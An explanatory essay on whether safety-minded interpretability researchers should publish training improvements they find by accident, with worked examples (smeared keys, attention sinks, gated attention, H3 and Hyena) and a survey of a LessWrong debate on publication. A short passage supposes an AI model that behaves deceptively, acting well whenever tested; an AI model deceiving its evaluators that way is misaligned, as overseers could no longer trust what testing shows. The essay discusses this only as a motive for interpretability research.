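# Publishing or withholding training improvements found by accident in interpretability research

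## What the question is about

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a trained neural network computes by examining the numbers inside it. Many enter the field because they worry about the safety of AI systems and want better ways to check them. Now and then, one of them accidentally finds a small change that makes networks of the same kind train faster or perform better. AI companies would like to have the change, but it may do little or nothing for safety. Researchers who share these worries disagree on whether the finder should publish it and what else she could reasonably do with it.

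At the end of December 2022, *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, by Fu, Dao and colleagues, introduced H3, a language-model design that borrowed from interpretability work. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* appeared in April 2023 on LessWrong, a discussion site that many AI safety researchers use. Leake's *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* began a further exchange there on 2 May 2024.

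### Transformers

Nearly all the language models behind today's chatbots are transformers. A transformer takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. It calculates these probabilities through a long series of multiplications and additions. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that govern these operations.

The first operation turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. Each layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them. At any depth, a vector is therefore the original plus the output of every layer so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running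 total the residual stream. They think of it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and the layers have no other way to pass results along. McCormick (2025) compares it to an assembly line, with each module adjusting the vector as it passes. A last operation converts the final vector into probabilities.

A transformer layer has two parts: attention, which moves information from one position in the text to another, and the MLP, a small network that works on each position separately. Without attention, a transformer could predict the next token only from the current one. It could learn that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack", but little else.

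Attention consists of several attention heads running side by side, each adding its own output to the stream. For the token at position *i*, a head computes a weight $A_{ij}$ for each position *j* up to and including *i*. The weights sum to one. The head then mixes the vectors at those positions in proportion to the weights:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position *j*, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices of learned parameters that determine what the head copies and in what form it writes the copy. The attention weights depend on the text, so most heads draw on different positions in different sentences. Some heads, called previous-token heads, put almost all their weight on position *i* − 1 whatever the sentence.

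Previous-token heads are useful because other heads build on them. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads, which locate an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. An induction head can do this only if each position contains information about the token just before it, which a previous-token head in an earlier layer supplies. That is why induction heads appeared only in models with at least two attention layers.

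### Training, loss and compute

Before training, the model's parameters are random, and so are its predictions. At each training step, a program feeds the model a batch of text, compares the predicted probabilities with the tokens that actually came next, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The adjustments are meant to lower the training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over the batch. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of about 1.39. Raising that probability to one half would lower the loss to about 0.69. Loss drops fast early in a run and very slowly later, so the last small reductions take the most training. When researchers compare two models, they usually compute the loss on text held back from training,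 which guards against rewarding memorisation.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. For a fixed model and batch size, every step takes about the same number of operations, so compute is proportional to the number of steps.

### What an interpretability researcher does all day

The researcher mostly writes short programs and studies plots. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) breaks reverse engineering a network into three steps: divide it into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. She might run a few thousand sentences through a small model, store the intermediate vectors, and plot which tokens each attention head attends to. One plot shows a stripe just beside the diagonal, meaning that the head attends from each token to the one before it, so she marks it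 as a candidate previous-token head. To test this, she replaces the head's output with zeros or with its average value and checks which predictions get worse.

The hypothesis often fails because single neurons and single heads tend to respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey and colleagues point out. The researcher then has to look for a better way of dividing the network up. Researchers simplify the task by choosing small models. Elhage and colleagues, for example, studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. Teams inside AI companies also study commercial models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei reports that Anthropic, which he co-founded, found more than 30 million "features", internal patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, in one of its mid-sized models. Its researchers have also traced short chains of reasoning, such as the steps from "Dallas"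 to "Texas" to "Austin" when a model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas.

The safety case for interpretability research starts from how AI systems are made. Amodei repeats a remark by his co-founder Chris Olah that developers grow these systems more than they build them. Developers choose the design, data and training procedure, but nobody designs the resulting mechanisms or can read them off the parameters. Testing a system's behaviour helps, but it works least well for deception, the problem that worries safety researchers most, because a deceptive system might behave well whenever someone tests it. Amodei hopes that researchers will eventually have a kind of "brain scan" that would directly reveal a tendency to lie or seek power. He describes an early exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some of them with interpretability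 tools.

That is still some way from routine use. Sharkey and colleagues concede that by January 2025 the field had produced few tools that make leading systems safer in the real world. They list improving how models train among the field's goals, alongside monitoring models for dangerous reasoning.

### Training improvements and compute gain

A training improvement is a change to a model's architecture, initialisation, optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters) or code that lets the model reach the same quality with less compute, or better quality with the same compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, plots capability against training compute and treats an innovation as a shift of the whole curve towards less compute. The horizontal distance between the old and new curves is the compute saved, and the vertical distance is the capability gained.

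The improvements at issue here need only a few lines of code, add almost no compute to a training step, and are easy to copy. Ease of copying matters most for publication, because a competent engineer who reads a one-sentence description of such a change can have it running the same afternoon. If the improvement were a complicated system that took a team months to build, a researcher could describe the idea and withhold the working code.

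The usual measure of size is the compute gain, also known as compute-equivalent gain. For a target loss *L*,

$$\text{compute gain} = \frac{C_{\text{old}}(L)}{C_{\text{new}}(L)}$$

where $C_{\text{old}}(L)$ is the compute that the old method needs to reach *L* and $C_{\text{new}}(L)$ is what the new method needs. If the old method takes three times as much compute to get there, the gain is 3, to use the example in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. A gain of 1 means no difference, and anything below 1 means that the change made matters worse.

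The measured gain can depend on the compute budget. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the gain as a function *f* of the compute budget *C*, so that the new method with a budget of *C*/*f*(*C*) matches the old method with a budget of *C*. A single figure such as "1.3" is the value of that function at one budget.

Gundlach and colleagues also give a sense of what counts as a large gain. They took a small transformer and swapped out, one at a time, components that the field had adopted over the years. Changing the activation function or position encoding brought small gains. Changing the normalisation (a rescaling of the vectors between layers) or the optimiser brought larger ones, though each was still less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate gains would give a combined improvement over the LSTM, an older type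 of network, by a factor of 21.7, but the experiment found a factor of 7.9.

### An invented example

The researcher in this example, her model and her numbers are all invented. She studies previous-token heads in a transformer with 124 million parameters. Looking at the formula for a head, she notices how little is left of it when the weight on position *i* − 1 is 1 and every other weight is 0:

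$$h_i = W_O W_V\, x_{i-1}$$

The head no longer selects anything. It applies a fixed transformation to the previous token's vector, and all the machinery for computing weights produces the same answer every time. She wonders whether such heads would still form if the model got the previous token for free. So she adds a shift in front of the first layer:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + s \odot x_{i-1}$$

Each vector now receives a copy of its left-hand neighbour, multiplied entry by entry by a list of learned numbers *s*. The change takes three lines of code and, if the vectors have 768 entries, adds 768 parameters to a model of 124 million.

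She retrains the model so she can study its attention heads, and notices from the loss curve that it reaches her target loss in 9,500 steps, while the original model needed 10,000. If a step takes the same amount of compute in both models, the compute gain is 10,000 / 9,500, or about 1.05.

The gain is only apparent so far. If the shift increases the compute per step by 1 per cent, the figure falls to 1.04, and at a little over 5 per cent the gain disappears. She has also run each version only once, and two runs of the same model can differ by chance.

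She could drop the matter and return to her research on previous-token heads. She could test the improvement with more runs and larger models to find out whether it is worth worrying about, but she would then be spending her weeks on a faster training recipe. She could publish it, either on its own or as a paragraph in her paper on the heads. She could share it with a few trusted colleagues, or write it down and keep it to herself. She could combine some of these options, and most leave the others open for later, but publishing does not because she cannot take it back.

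### Why withhold it, and why not

The reason to withhold the improvement is that publishing it could leave less time to develop ways of checking powerful models. Amodei describes a race between interpretability and the growing intelligence of models. In his essay he bet that interpretability would mature into a reliable diagnostic within five to ten years, and he feared that enormously powerful systems could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If he is right, cheaper training brings those systems closer without making the diagnostic ready any sooner. Safety researchers call this kind of side effect a capabilities externality. The effect can also compound, because efficiency gains let researchers run more experiments for the same money, somewhat as extra computers would, as OpenAI observed in an older post on algorithmic efficiency. A gain of 1.05 wouldn't decide anything alone, but many people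 do this sort of research, and the small gains could add up if all of them publish what they find by accident. As far as the researcher can tell, the shift doesn't help anyone check a model.

The reason to publish is also time, because secrecy slows safety work. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* argues that a solution probably needs many people who build on one another's results, and that newcomers and people with few connections never see what circulates only in private. Publication also brings criticism, which catches mistakes. Amodei worries about speed, but he wants academics and independent researchers to join in, which they can hardly do without access to the findings. In the invented case, the finding is hard to separate from the training improvement. If previous-token heads stop forming once the model has the shift, that is good evidence about what the heads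 were for, and a paper that leaves the shift out loses its best experiment. Withholding the shift may also achieve very little, because an engineer at an AI company may already have tried the same three lines, or may try them next month. The company would then have the result while the researcher's colleagues went without it.

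## How interpretability findings turn into training improvements

Real improvements like the shift in the invented example have come about in three ways. Some people noticed a network doing something inefficiently and built in a more efficient operation with the same effect. Others looked inside a network, saw something going wrong and fixed it. Still others turned a mechanism that interpretability researchers had described into a test for new designs. In most of these cases, the person who improved the model had either read about the finding later or looked inside networks for reasons unrelated to safety.

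### Building in the previous token

In March 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic published *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, which describes an experiment similar to the invented one. They investigated whether induction heads explain in-context learning, a language model's ability to predict later tokens in a text better than early ones by drawing on what came before. They measured this ability as the drop in loss between the 50th token and the 500th.

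The experiment depends on how a head decides where to attend. From the residual stream at each position, the head computes a query and a key, both short vectors. The score $s_{ij}$ is large when the query at position *i* matches the key at position *j*, and the softmax function converts the scores into attention weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

An induction head can find its target only if the target's key reflects the preceding token. In the first layer, a key reflects only its own token, so ordinary transformers need a previous-token head to add information about the token before it.

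Olsson and colleagues supplied the information directly. In their "smeared key" architecture, every head *h* has one extra learned number, $\alpha^h$, and its keys become

$$k^h_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k^h_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\bigr)\,k^h_{j-1}$$

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the new key is a weighted average of a token's own key and the key of the token before it. The first token has no predecessor, so it keeps its own key. If mixing in the previous token's key doesn't help a head, training can push $\sigma(\alpha^h)$ towards 1, which restores ordinary attention.

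They made this change to test whether induction heads are responsible for in-context learning. Ordinary transformers with two or more layers acquire most of their in-context learning abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. Their measured in-context learning jumps from below 0.15 to about 0.4 and stays there. Induction heads form during the same stretch, and the loss curve has a bump. The models' predictions also change in ways consistent with induction heads. On the opening of a Harry Potter book, they get better at completing "The Dursleys" once the name has appeared, and worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" always preceded "Dursley" earlier in the text. One-layer models show none of these changes. If induction heads are responsible, smeared keys should let a one-layer model acquire in-context learning, and might let deeper models acquire it sooner. Both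 happened. Olsson and colleagues rate the result as medium-strength evidence for small models and weak evidence for large ones, where other mechanisms may contribute.

Here the same people made the finding and the change, and any benefit to training was incidental and may have been small. The experiment measured when in-context learning appeared, not whether the change reduced the compute needed to reach a given final loss. For large models the abrupt stretch comes perhaps 1 to 2 per cent of the way through training, so getting past it sooner saves at most 1 or 2 per cent, unless smeared keys also improve the model afterwards.

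In 2025 a hobbyist made a similar change in order to save time. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small GPT-2-style model as fast as possible, and one of its contributors, who works outside AI, added a component called the smear module. The reasoning was short. Several heads in a transformer commonly turn into previous-token heads, and attention is a wasteful way to look back one position. An ordinary head reading 2,048 tokens computes about 2.1 million scores, one for each pair of positions, and a previous-token head then puts nearly all its weight on some two thousand of them. The smear module does the job with one multiplication and one addition per vector entry:

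$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + g_i\, x_{i-1}$$

This differs from the invented researcher's shift only in the multiplier. She used a fixed list of learned numbers, whereas $g_i$ is a single number that a small sigmoid gate computes from 12 entries of a token's embedding, its vector before the first layer. The gate can therefore add more of the previous token for some tokens than for others. In the trained model, $g_i$ averages about 0.07, so a typical vector is the token's own embedding plus 7 per cent of the previous token's. The module also does more than smeared keys, which change only what a head matches on, because it adds the previous token to the residual stream, where every later head and MLP can use it.

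The contributor describes the module using the interpretability researchers' term, "previous token head", and starts from an observation about what heads do, but does not credit the induction-heads paper. The four papers in the reference list are about training data composition, attention sinks, longer contexts and an optimiser. By 2025, people who train small models commonly knew that previous-token heads existed, so it is hard to say more about the idea's source than that it was in circulation.

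The contributor also recommended studying trained models for ideas. In one example, the model perfectly predicted an odd web address the second time it appeared. Working out how it did so gave the contributor an idea of what the last layer was for, and led to a change in the attention windows that improved the result. An interpretability researcher might have done the same work, but the contributor was looking for ways to improve training, so the gains were not accidental.

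The smear module was one of sixteen changes that together cut the record time by about a fifth over three months, from roughly three minutes to 2 minutes 20 seconds. The module must account for only a fraction of that reduction, and the contributor warned that not all of the changes would carry over to larger models.

### Repairing attention sinks

The weights in the softmax formula are always positive and add up to one. This works well when the text contains something relevant for the head to copy. When nothing in the text is relevant, the head still has to distribute the same total weight, and whatever receives it gets mixed into the output.

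Xiao, Tian and colleagues at MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Meta and NVIDIA encountered the consequences while trying to make chatbots handle conversations of unlimited length efficiently (*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, 2023). To save memory, a program can store the keys and values of only the most recent tokens (the values are the vectors $W_V x_j$ that heads copy). The team measured the effect on perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. When they stored only the last 1,024 tokens of a long book, the perplexity of Meta's Llama-2-13B model rose to 5,158. When they stored the first four tokens and the last 1,020, it was 5.40.

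Xiao and colleagues found the reason by plotting attention weights. In all but the two lowest layers of a related model, the heads put a great deal of weight on the first token, whether or not it was relevant to what followed. Perplexity stayed at 5.60 when they replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, so the tokens' meaning did not matter. They call such tokens attention sinks. Their explanation is that unneeded weight has to go somewhere, and training easily directs it to the first token because every later position can attend to it. Deleting that token from memory removes a large part of the softmax denominator, which changes the weights on all the other tokens.

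One remedy, which Xiao and colleagues credit to Miller, is to add 1 to the denominator, so that all the weights can shrink towards zero when all the scores are very low. Another is to start every training text with an extra learned token that serves only as the sink. They trained three models with 160 million parameters to compare the two remedies with standard attention. The model with the learned sink token worked properly with only that token kept in memory, while the standard model needed several early tokens. With four early tokens kept in memory, the three models had perplexities of 18.05, 18.01 and 18.02. The remedies made long conversations easier without changing the model's basic quality.

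A version of the first remedy is in a much larger model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models that anyone can download, the larger of which has 116.8 billion parameters. Each attention head *h* has a learned number $b_h$ in its denominator:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b_h} + \sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

With $b_h = 0$ this is Miller's formula. OpenAI notes the similarity to off-by-one attention and attention sinks, citing both Miller and Xiao and colleagues, and explains that the term lets a head attend to nothing. The architecture section gives no figure for the term's effect. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) still found sinks in the smaller gpt-oss model, with heads attending to the first token, particularly in the middle layers. It suggests that this happens because the learned term absorbs attention weight but adds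 nothing to the output, so the model still uses the first token whenever it needs a constant contribution.

The largest measured improvement in this group came from a gate. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, most of them on Alibaba's Qwen team, compared more than 30 variants of attention. The best one multiplies what a head has gathered by a sigmoid gate before passing it on:

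$$h_i = W_O \Bigl[\, \sigma(W_g\, x_i) \odot \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j \Bigr]$$

$W_g$ is a new matrix of learned parameters. The attention weights still sum to one, but a gate near zero now discards the result, so a head with nothing useful to copy no longer needs a sink. The main comparison was between mixture-of-experts models, each trained on 400 billion tokens. These models activate only some of their parameters for each token (here 2.54 billion out of 15 billion). The table gives perplexity and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects.

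| Variant tested by Qiu and colleagues | Attention on the first token | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% | 6.026 | 58.79 |
| Gate on every entry of a head's output | 4.8% | 5.761 | 60.82 |
| One gate per head | 7.3% | 5.792 | 60.05 |
| Gate on the values instead | 29.7% | 5.820 | 59.17 |
| Gate that ignores the current token | 36.4% | 5.917 | 59.02 |
| Gate that cannot go below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.900 | 60.05 |

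The gates slowed the models down by less than 2 per cent, and the version with one gate per head added only 1.6 million parameters. By comparison, adding 400 million parameters as extra experts lowered perplexity only to 5.964. Qiu and colleagues also trained a conventional model with 1.7 billion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens, and there the gates lowered perplexity by less, from 6.180 to 6.130. The gates also made training more stable. In one setting, the ungated model broke down completely at a high learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters), while the gated model trained normally and did slightly better than it had at a lower rate.

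The gates seem to help partly for reasons other than removing the sink. In the last row of the table, a gate that cannot go below 0.5 leaves the sink almost untouched but still gives nearly half of the perplexity improvement. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the non-linear step that the gate puts between $W_V$ and $W_O$, which in an ordinary head follow one another directly and so amount to a single matrix. They attribute the rest to sparsity, meaning that most gate values are close to zero, which also removes the sink. The sink's absence seems to matter most in very long texts. After Qiu and colleagues extended the models to handle 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.82 on a long-text test against 31.65 for the ungated one, though they say they have no rigorous explanation for the difference.

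Qiu and colleagues began by studying architecture and found the gates' effect on attention sinks only in later analysis. Many earlier designs contained gates, but no one had isolated what the gates did. One such design uses them to choose among several "experts" inside an attention head. When Qiu and colleagues reduced it to a single expert, most of its advantage remained, which suggested that the gate itself was responsible. They name Bondarenko and colleagues (2023) as their closest predecessors. That earlier work used gates to let heads do nothing in smaller text and image models, with the aim of making models that compress well. Looking inside networks helped explain why the gates worked and probably helped make them attractive.

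The later conference version of *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* reports that Qwen3-Next, a model family Alibaba released in 2025, uses the best gate. Sebastian Raschka's *gated attention* confirms this from the code, which multiplies each head's result by a sigmoid gate just before the output matrix. The model has 80 billion parameters and uses 3 billion per token, according to DeepLearning.AI's news item *Qwen3-Next employs hybrid attention for long context inputs*.

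Circuit-level work on sinks has continued since these repairs. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) finds that, in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, deleting just the constants the model adds to its queries drastically weakens the sink. By then, OpenAI and Alibaba had both released models with remedies. To develop them, they needed to know that sinks existed and roughly why, which the plots from 2023 had already shown.

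### Using induction heads to test new designs

Attention computes a score between each token and every earlier one, so the work for a text of *n* tokens grows as O(*n*²). Going from 2,048 tokens to 65,536 makes the text 32 times longer but requires 1,024 times as many scores. Researchers have long looked for a method that needs less computation. One candidate is the state space model, which processes text from left to right and updates a fixed-size summary, called the state, at every token. During training, a program can compute all the updates together in O(*n* log *n*) time, so the same increase in length takes about 47 times as long. However, state space models were noticeably worse at language.

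Fu and colleagues used interpretability research to find out why. Olsson and colleagues had argued that induction heads produce most in-context learning, so Fu and colleagues turned an induction head's behaviour into a test. The model reads 30 tokens of nonsense containing a special marker. When the marker reappears at the end, the model has to give the token that followed it the first time. In a second test, associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3" and then has to give the number paired with one of the letters. Fu and colleagues trace this second test to a 2016 paper on a different kind of network.

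Two existing state space designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces, did badly on both. Fu and colleagues concluded that the designs lacked two abilities. They could not remember the token that came after a particular event, and they could not compare tokens in different parts of the text. H3, the layer they built to supply both, combines two state space models (SSMs) with multiplications:

$$Q \odot \mathrm{SSM}_{\mathrm{diag}}\bigl(\mathrm{SSM}_{\mathrm{shift}}(K) \odot V\bigr)$$

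*Q*, *K* and *V* are three different projections of the input, analogous to queries, keys and values. The shift model stores the last few tokens. Multiplying its output by *V* passes on a value only when the right token came just before it, which is similar to what a previous-token head does for an induction head. The diagonal model then stores that value for the rest of the text, and multiplying by *Q* outputs it when the matching token appears again.

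The next table lists test scores for two-layer models and perplexity for 12-layer models. Fu and colleagues trained the 12-layer models, which have about 125 million parameters, on 50 billion tokens of web text. The last column covers hybrids that keep two ordinary attention layers.

| Design tested by Fu and colleagues | Induction test | Recall test | Perplexity | Perplexity as a hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
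| Guessing at random | 5.0 | 25.0 | – | – |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 | – |

H3 closed most of the gap to the transformer, and the H3 hybrid overtook the transformer. The last column makes the contribution of interpretability look smaller, though. Gated State Spaces failed the induction test almost completely, but with two attention layers it came within 0.2 of the H3 hybrid. A transformer needs only two attention layers to form induction heads, so the hybrids may have got that ability from attention and had less need of a recurrent layer that could also do it. The tests are better at explaining why the pure state space models were weak than at predicting which hybrid would be best.

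Fu and colleagues then trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters. The largest had a perplexity of 5.4 on a standard collection of texts, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, an older transformer of the same size trained on the same collection. The paper also introduced a faster algorithm for running state space models on graphics processors, which made training at that size practical but did not come from the work on induction heads.

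Two months later, an overlapping group, mostly at Stanford, published a successor, *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023). They describe their tasks as grounded in mechanistic interpretability and cite Elhage, Olsson and others. They made the induction and recall tests harder by enlarging the vocabulary and lengthening the texts, up to hundreds of thousands of tokens. From the results, they identified properties of attention that a substitute should share, including that its operation depends on the text and that it can reach back any distance. Their substitute, Hyena, alternates very long filters with multiplications and also scales as O(*n* log *n*). On the longest recall and reasoning tasks, it was more than 50 percentage points more accurate than other attention-free designs.

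Poli and colleagues also checked whether models that did well on such tasks did well on real language. At 335 million parameters, on texts of about 2,000 tokens, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity using 20 per cent less computation, a compute gain of 1.25. The advantage grows with length, and at 64,000 tokens Hyena ran 100 times faster than an optimised version of attention. This is the clearest case of a measured compute gain from a design whose inventors say interpretability guided them.

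Mamba, which Gu and Dao introduced later in 2023, belongs to the same family. Dao was a joint first author of H3, and Fu and colleagues thank Gu for discussing its architecture. Sebastian Raschka's *hybrid attention* includes the second version, Mamba-2, among the recurrent layers that designers now combine with attention. People and techniques therefore connect H3 to models in current use, but shared authors do not establish how much of the later design derives from induction heads.

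Fu, Poli and their colleagues deliberately looked for guidance on building better language models, but Olsson and colleagues had not intended to provide it. They had introduced their study as a contribution to safety, and within ten months other people had made it into a benchmark for possible replacements for attention. The only training improvement in their paper that a cautious colleague could have asked them to leave out was the smeared keys. Fu and colleagues did not need those, because they used the paper's main result, its account of what induction heads do.

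### Have such improvements reached large models?

H3 caused some alarm among safety researchers and was one reason for writing *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* Later in 2023, another LessWrong post presented H3 as a real example of a danger that had until then been mostly theoretical. Lawrence Chan, a co-author of the earlier piece, replied that H3 should not change anyone's mind very much. Other authors had credited interpretability for capability gains before, he wrote, but as far as he knew none of those gains had contributed to state-of-the-art models or persisted as models grew. He appealed to the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods given more compute eventually tend to beat designs that build in human insight. He did not conclude that people should publish everything. Because so few improvements last, he argued, we learn little from each case,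 and a single one that did last could have a very large effect.

Others in the discussion disputed the comparison. One commenter said that interpretability had so far produced about as few lasting gains for safety as for capabilities, and that far more papers tried to use it for capabilities. All the capability papers seemed to build on Anthropic's broad studies of how transformers work. The only new safety method the commenter could name was steering a model by adding vectors to its internal activations, which had come from a narrower effort to understand what models value. The commenter advised studying values and leaving general mechanisms alone. Another participant replied that broad research is more likely to help with problems nobody has thought of yet.

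Three years later, Chan's claim can be partly checked against public information about large models. Hybrids like those Fu and colleagues tried at 2.7 billion parameters are now common at much larger sizes. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters, has 45 recurrent layers and 15 attention layers, by Raschka's count. Qwen Team's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a successor with 125 billion parameters and the same three-to-one ratio. In a test with 25-billion-parameter models, the hybrid averaged 53.81 on nine benchmarks, while a pure attention model averaged 49.87. The stated reason for keeping some attention is that a fixed-size state cannot retrieve earlier tokens exactly. Fu and colleagues had measured a similar weakness with their recall test.

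The recurrent layers show a closer resemblance. They are Gated DeltaNet layers, which pass their keys through a short convolution that mixes each key with those of the few tokens before it. The smeared key of 2022 is the simplest case of this operation, with two tokens and one learned number. H3's shift model was also a short convolution. Qwen Team explains that the convolution gives the layer built-in access to nearby context before the layer compresses the text into its state. But the report attributes the layer to earlier work on recurrent architectures and cites no interpretability research for it. Convolutions over neighbouring inputs are decades old, and an engineer could easily arrive at one without having heard of induction heads. The inventors of Gated DeltaNet may have learned something from H3 or from tests like H3's, but Qwen Team's account doesn't establish this, so the resemblance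 shouldn't be counted as influence.

For attention sinks, unlike the earlier cases, the link from research to released models is documented. OpenAI cites the sink research when describing the learned term in gpt-oss, and Alibaba's researchers both studied the effect of gates on sinks and put the gate into a released model. So findings from looking inside networks have now reached large models. Whether this refutes Chan depends on how one reads his claim about state-of-the-art models, since OpenAI's own tests put gpt-oss-120b only near o4-mini, one of its smaller commercial models at the time. OpenAI does not say how much the learned term helped, and the gate's benefit only partly involves sinks. The people who discovered sinks were also trying to run chatbots on less memory, so the case is little evidence about safety research. Chan and his readers were worried about the work on circuits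 by safety-minded teams, and the last documented examples of that work's influence are still H3 and Hyena, at a few billion parameters.

That record covers only what companies choose to disclose. Alibaba and OpenAI described these models because they were releasing them for others to run. Developers reveal much less about the design of their leading commercial models, and an engineer who got an idea from an interpretability paper has no particular reason to mention it. Any of those models could use smeared keys or something similar, and outsiders couldn't tell.

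## When an accidental finding counts as capabilities work

Many safety researchers think that people who worry about powerful AI should avoid capabilities work, research that makes AI systems more capable or cheaper to build. It is less clear whether accidentally finding a faster way to train a network counts as capabilities work. LessWrong users argued about the boundary in May 2024, under Tamsin Leake's post asking people to stop publishing AI research.

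### Direction and size

Leake describes a race between people who want to build a superintelligence of any kind and alignment researchers, who want to build one with good aims. She considers the alignment researchers' task much harder, and they have fewer people and less money. A published idea therefore reaches many more people who will use it to build any superintelligence than who will use it to build an aligned one. She also suspects that alignment researchers reason better on average and so depend less on other people's ideas. She advises discussing AI research privately with trusted colleagues or keeping it to oneself.

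Leake's test compares the number of days that publishing a result saves alignment researchers with the number of days by which it brings dangerous systems closer. Publishing helps if the first number is larger and does harm if the second is. Leake thinks that publishing research about AI almost always does harm, and that the amount of harm hardly matters. She tells researchers who expect their idea to have little effect that a small step in the wrong direction is still in the wrong direction, and that the outcome depends on many small steps. When people point out that an idea is already public, she replies that a public idea can still get more or less attention. She compares it to a ship that has 85 per cent sailed, which nobody should help to reach 87 per cent.

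Her argument about small effects is better than it may look. One commenter in a related discussion observed that hardly anyone's work, in alignment or capabilities, moves anything important forward by even a couple of months. A researcher who ignores her effect on capabilities because it is tiny ought to ignore her contribution to safety too. But the sign of *a* − *b* often depends on how large the two effects are. If the invented researcher's shift brings dangerous systems a minute closer, and leaving it out of her paper delays other interpretability researchers by a day, she should publish. Another commenter objected that someone who tolerates no capabilities progress could never talk about AI in a group, so Leake has to name an amount she would accept.

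Leake was more moderate in the comments than in the post. She agreed that people should do whatever has the best expected consequences, but wanted them to weigh publication instead of publishing by default. When someone asked what was good to publish, she suggested decision theory, work on what goals to give an AI, and a few other theoretical subjects, though she worried that an irresponsible company could misuse even these. One commenter thought that merely mentioning "agency" in connection with AI already helps capabilities. Another asked about music generation, models of primate vision, Judea Pearl and Alan Turing, and found it hard to see a principled boundary that would not condemn science in general.

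### Gao and Chan on tested ideas

Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, replied that Leake greatly overestimated how easily people help capabilities by accident. He made an exception for alignment researchers who work directly on capabilities, and thought they should stop. He wrote that ideas that help a lot are hard to find, and most machine-learning papers contain none. A researcher without a strong reputation struggles to interest others even in a good idea, because they are busy promoting their own. In his view, the field has too many ideas and too little knowledge of which ones are right, so people have learned to ignore an idea until it has strong experimental evidence or the endorsement of someone they respect.

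The NanoGPT speedrun illustrates how much time people can save by knowing which training ideas work. The contributor who added the smear module said the best way to reach a good idea is to have twenty bad ones first and learn from them. If each idea takes a day to test, pointing out the good one saves about twenty days, whereas suggesting another untested one adds a day. LessWrong has many untested ideas. In one discussion, a commenter guessed that transformers spend their early training steps correcting a poor distribution of initial weights, and that starting closer to the final distribution might save those steps. AI companies would benefit if this were true, but on Gao's account the comment gives them very little, because they would still have to test it.

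Gao also thought that caution had drawbacks. Alignment researchers learn a lot from understanding how leading capabilities researchers expect to succeed, and people who are afraid to discuss the subject may become afraid to think about it.

Lawrence Chan agreed with Gao and said he had softened his own position over the previous year. He then gave a rule that closely fits the accidental finding. If a researcher finds a better initialisation, a way to get more out of GPUs or some other simple trick, and confirms in small or medium-sized experiments that it works, she should reconsider publishing it. But he thought this would rarely happen by accident. He said that going out of your way to test a capability idea should be an obvious sign that "you're basically doing capabilities", and suggested that a researcher who does so might return to the safety work she had meant to do.

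Part of Chan's reason was that people outside the leading companies can't see how far ahead those companies are, so they overestimate how new their own ideas are. Someone too frightened to investigate an idea may keep overestimating it. Chan also thought that newcomers learn a flattering history of the field, in which insight led to progress. Several standard techniques, such as the Adam optimiser, arguably turned out to work for different reasons than their inventors thought, and many elegant ideas from the same years were useless.

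In a longer comment, Chan argued that if nobody can recognise a true insight without experiments, then most of the effort behind one goes into training better models. Leake's advice would then only ask people who do capabilities work not to share it, which her readers already accepted. He also reversed her claim about who needs outside ideas more, arguing that researchers with theories of deceptive AI depend more on other people's criticism. Anyone can make a change and see whether the loss falls, but there is no comparable way to measure whether such a theory makes sense.

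This is more reassuring for little-known researchers with untested ideas than for respected teams, whose endorsement helps make people take an idea seriously. If Anthropic's interpretability team mentioned in passing that a three-line change had lowered the loss, many engineers would try it the same week. The accidental finding also falls between Gao's two categories. The hypothetical researcher has more than a guess, because her work happened to produce a loss curve, but a single pair of runs is much less than a test.

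### Aim, testing, ratio and measurement

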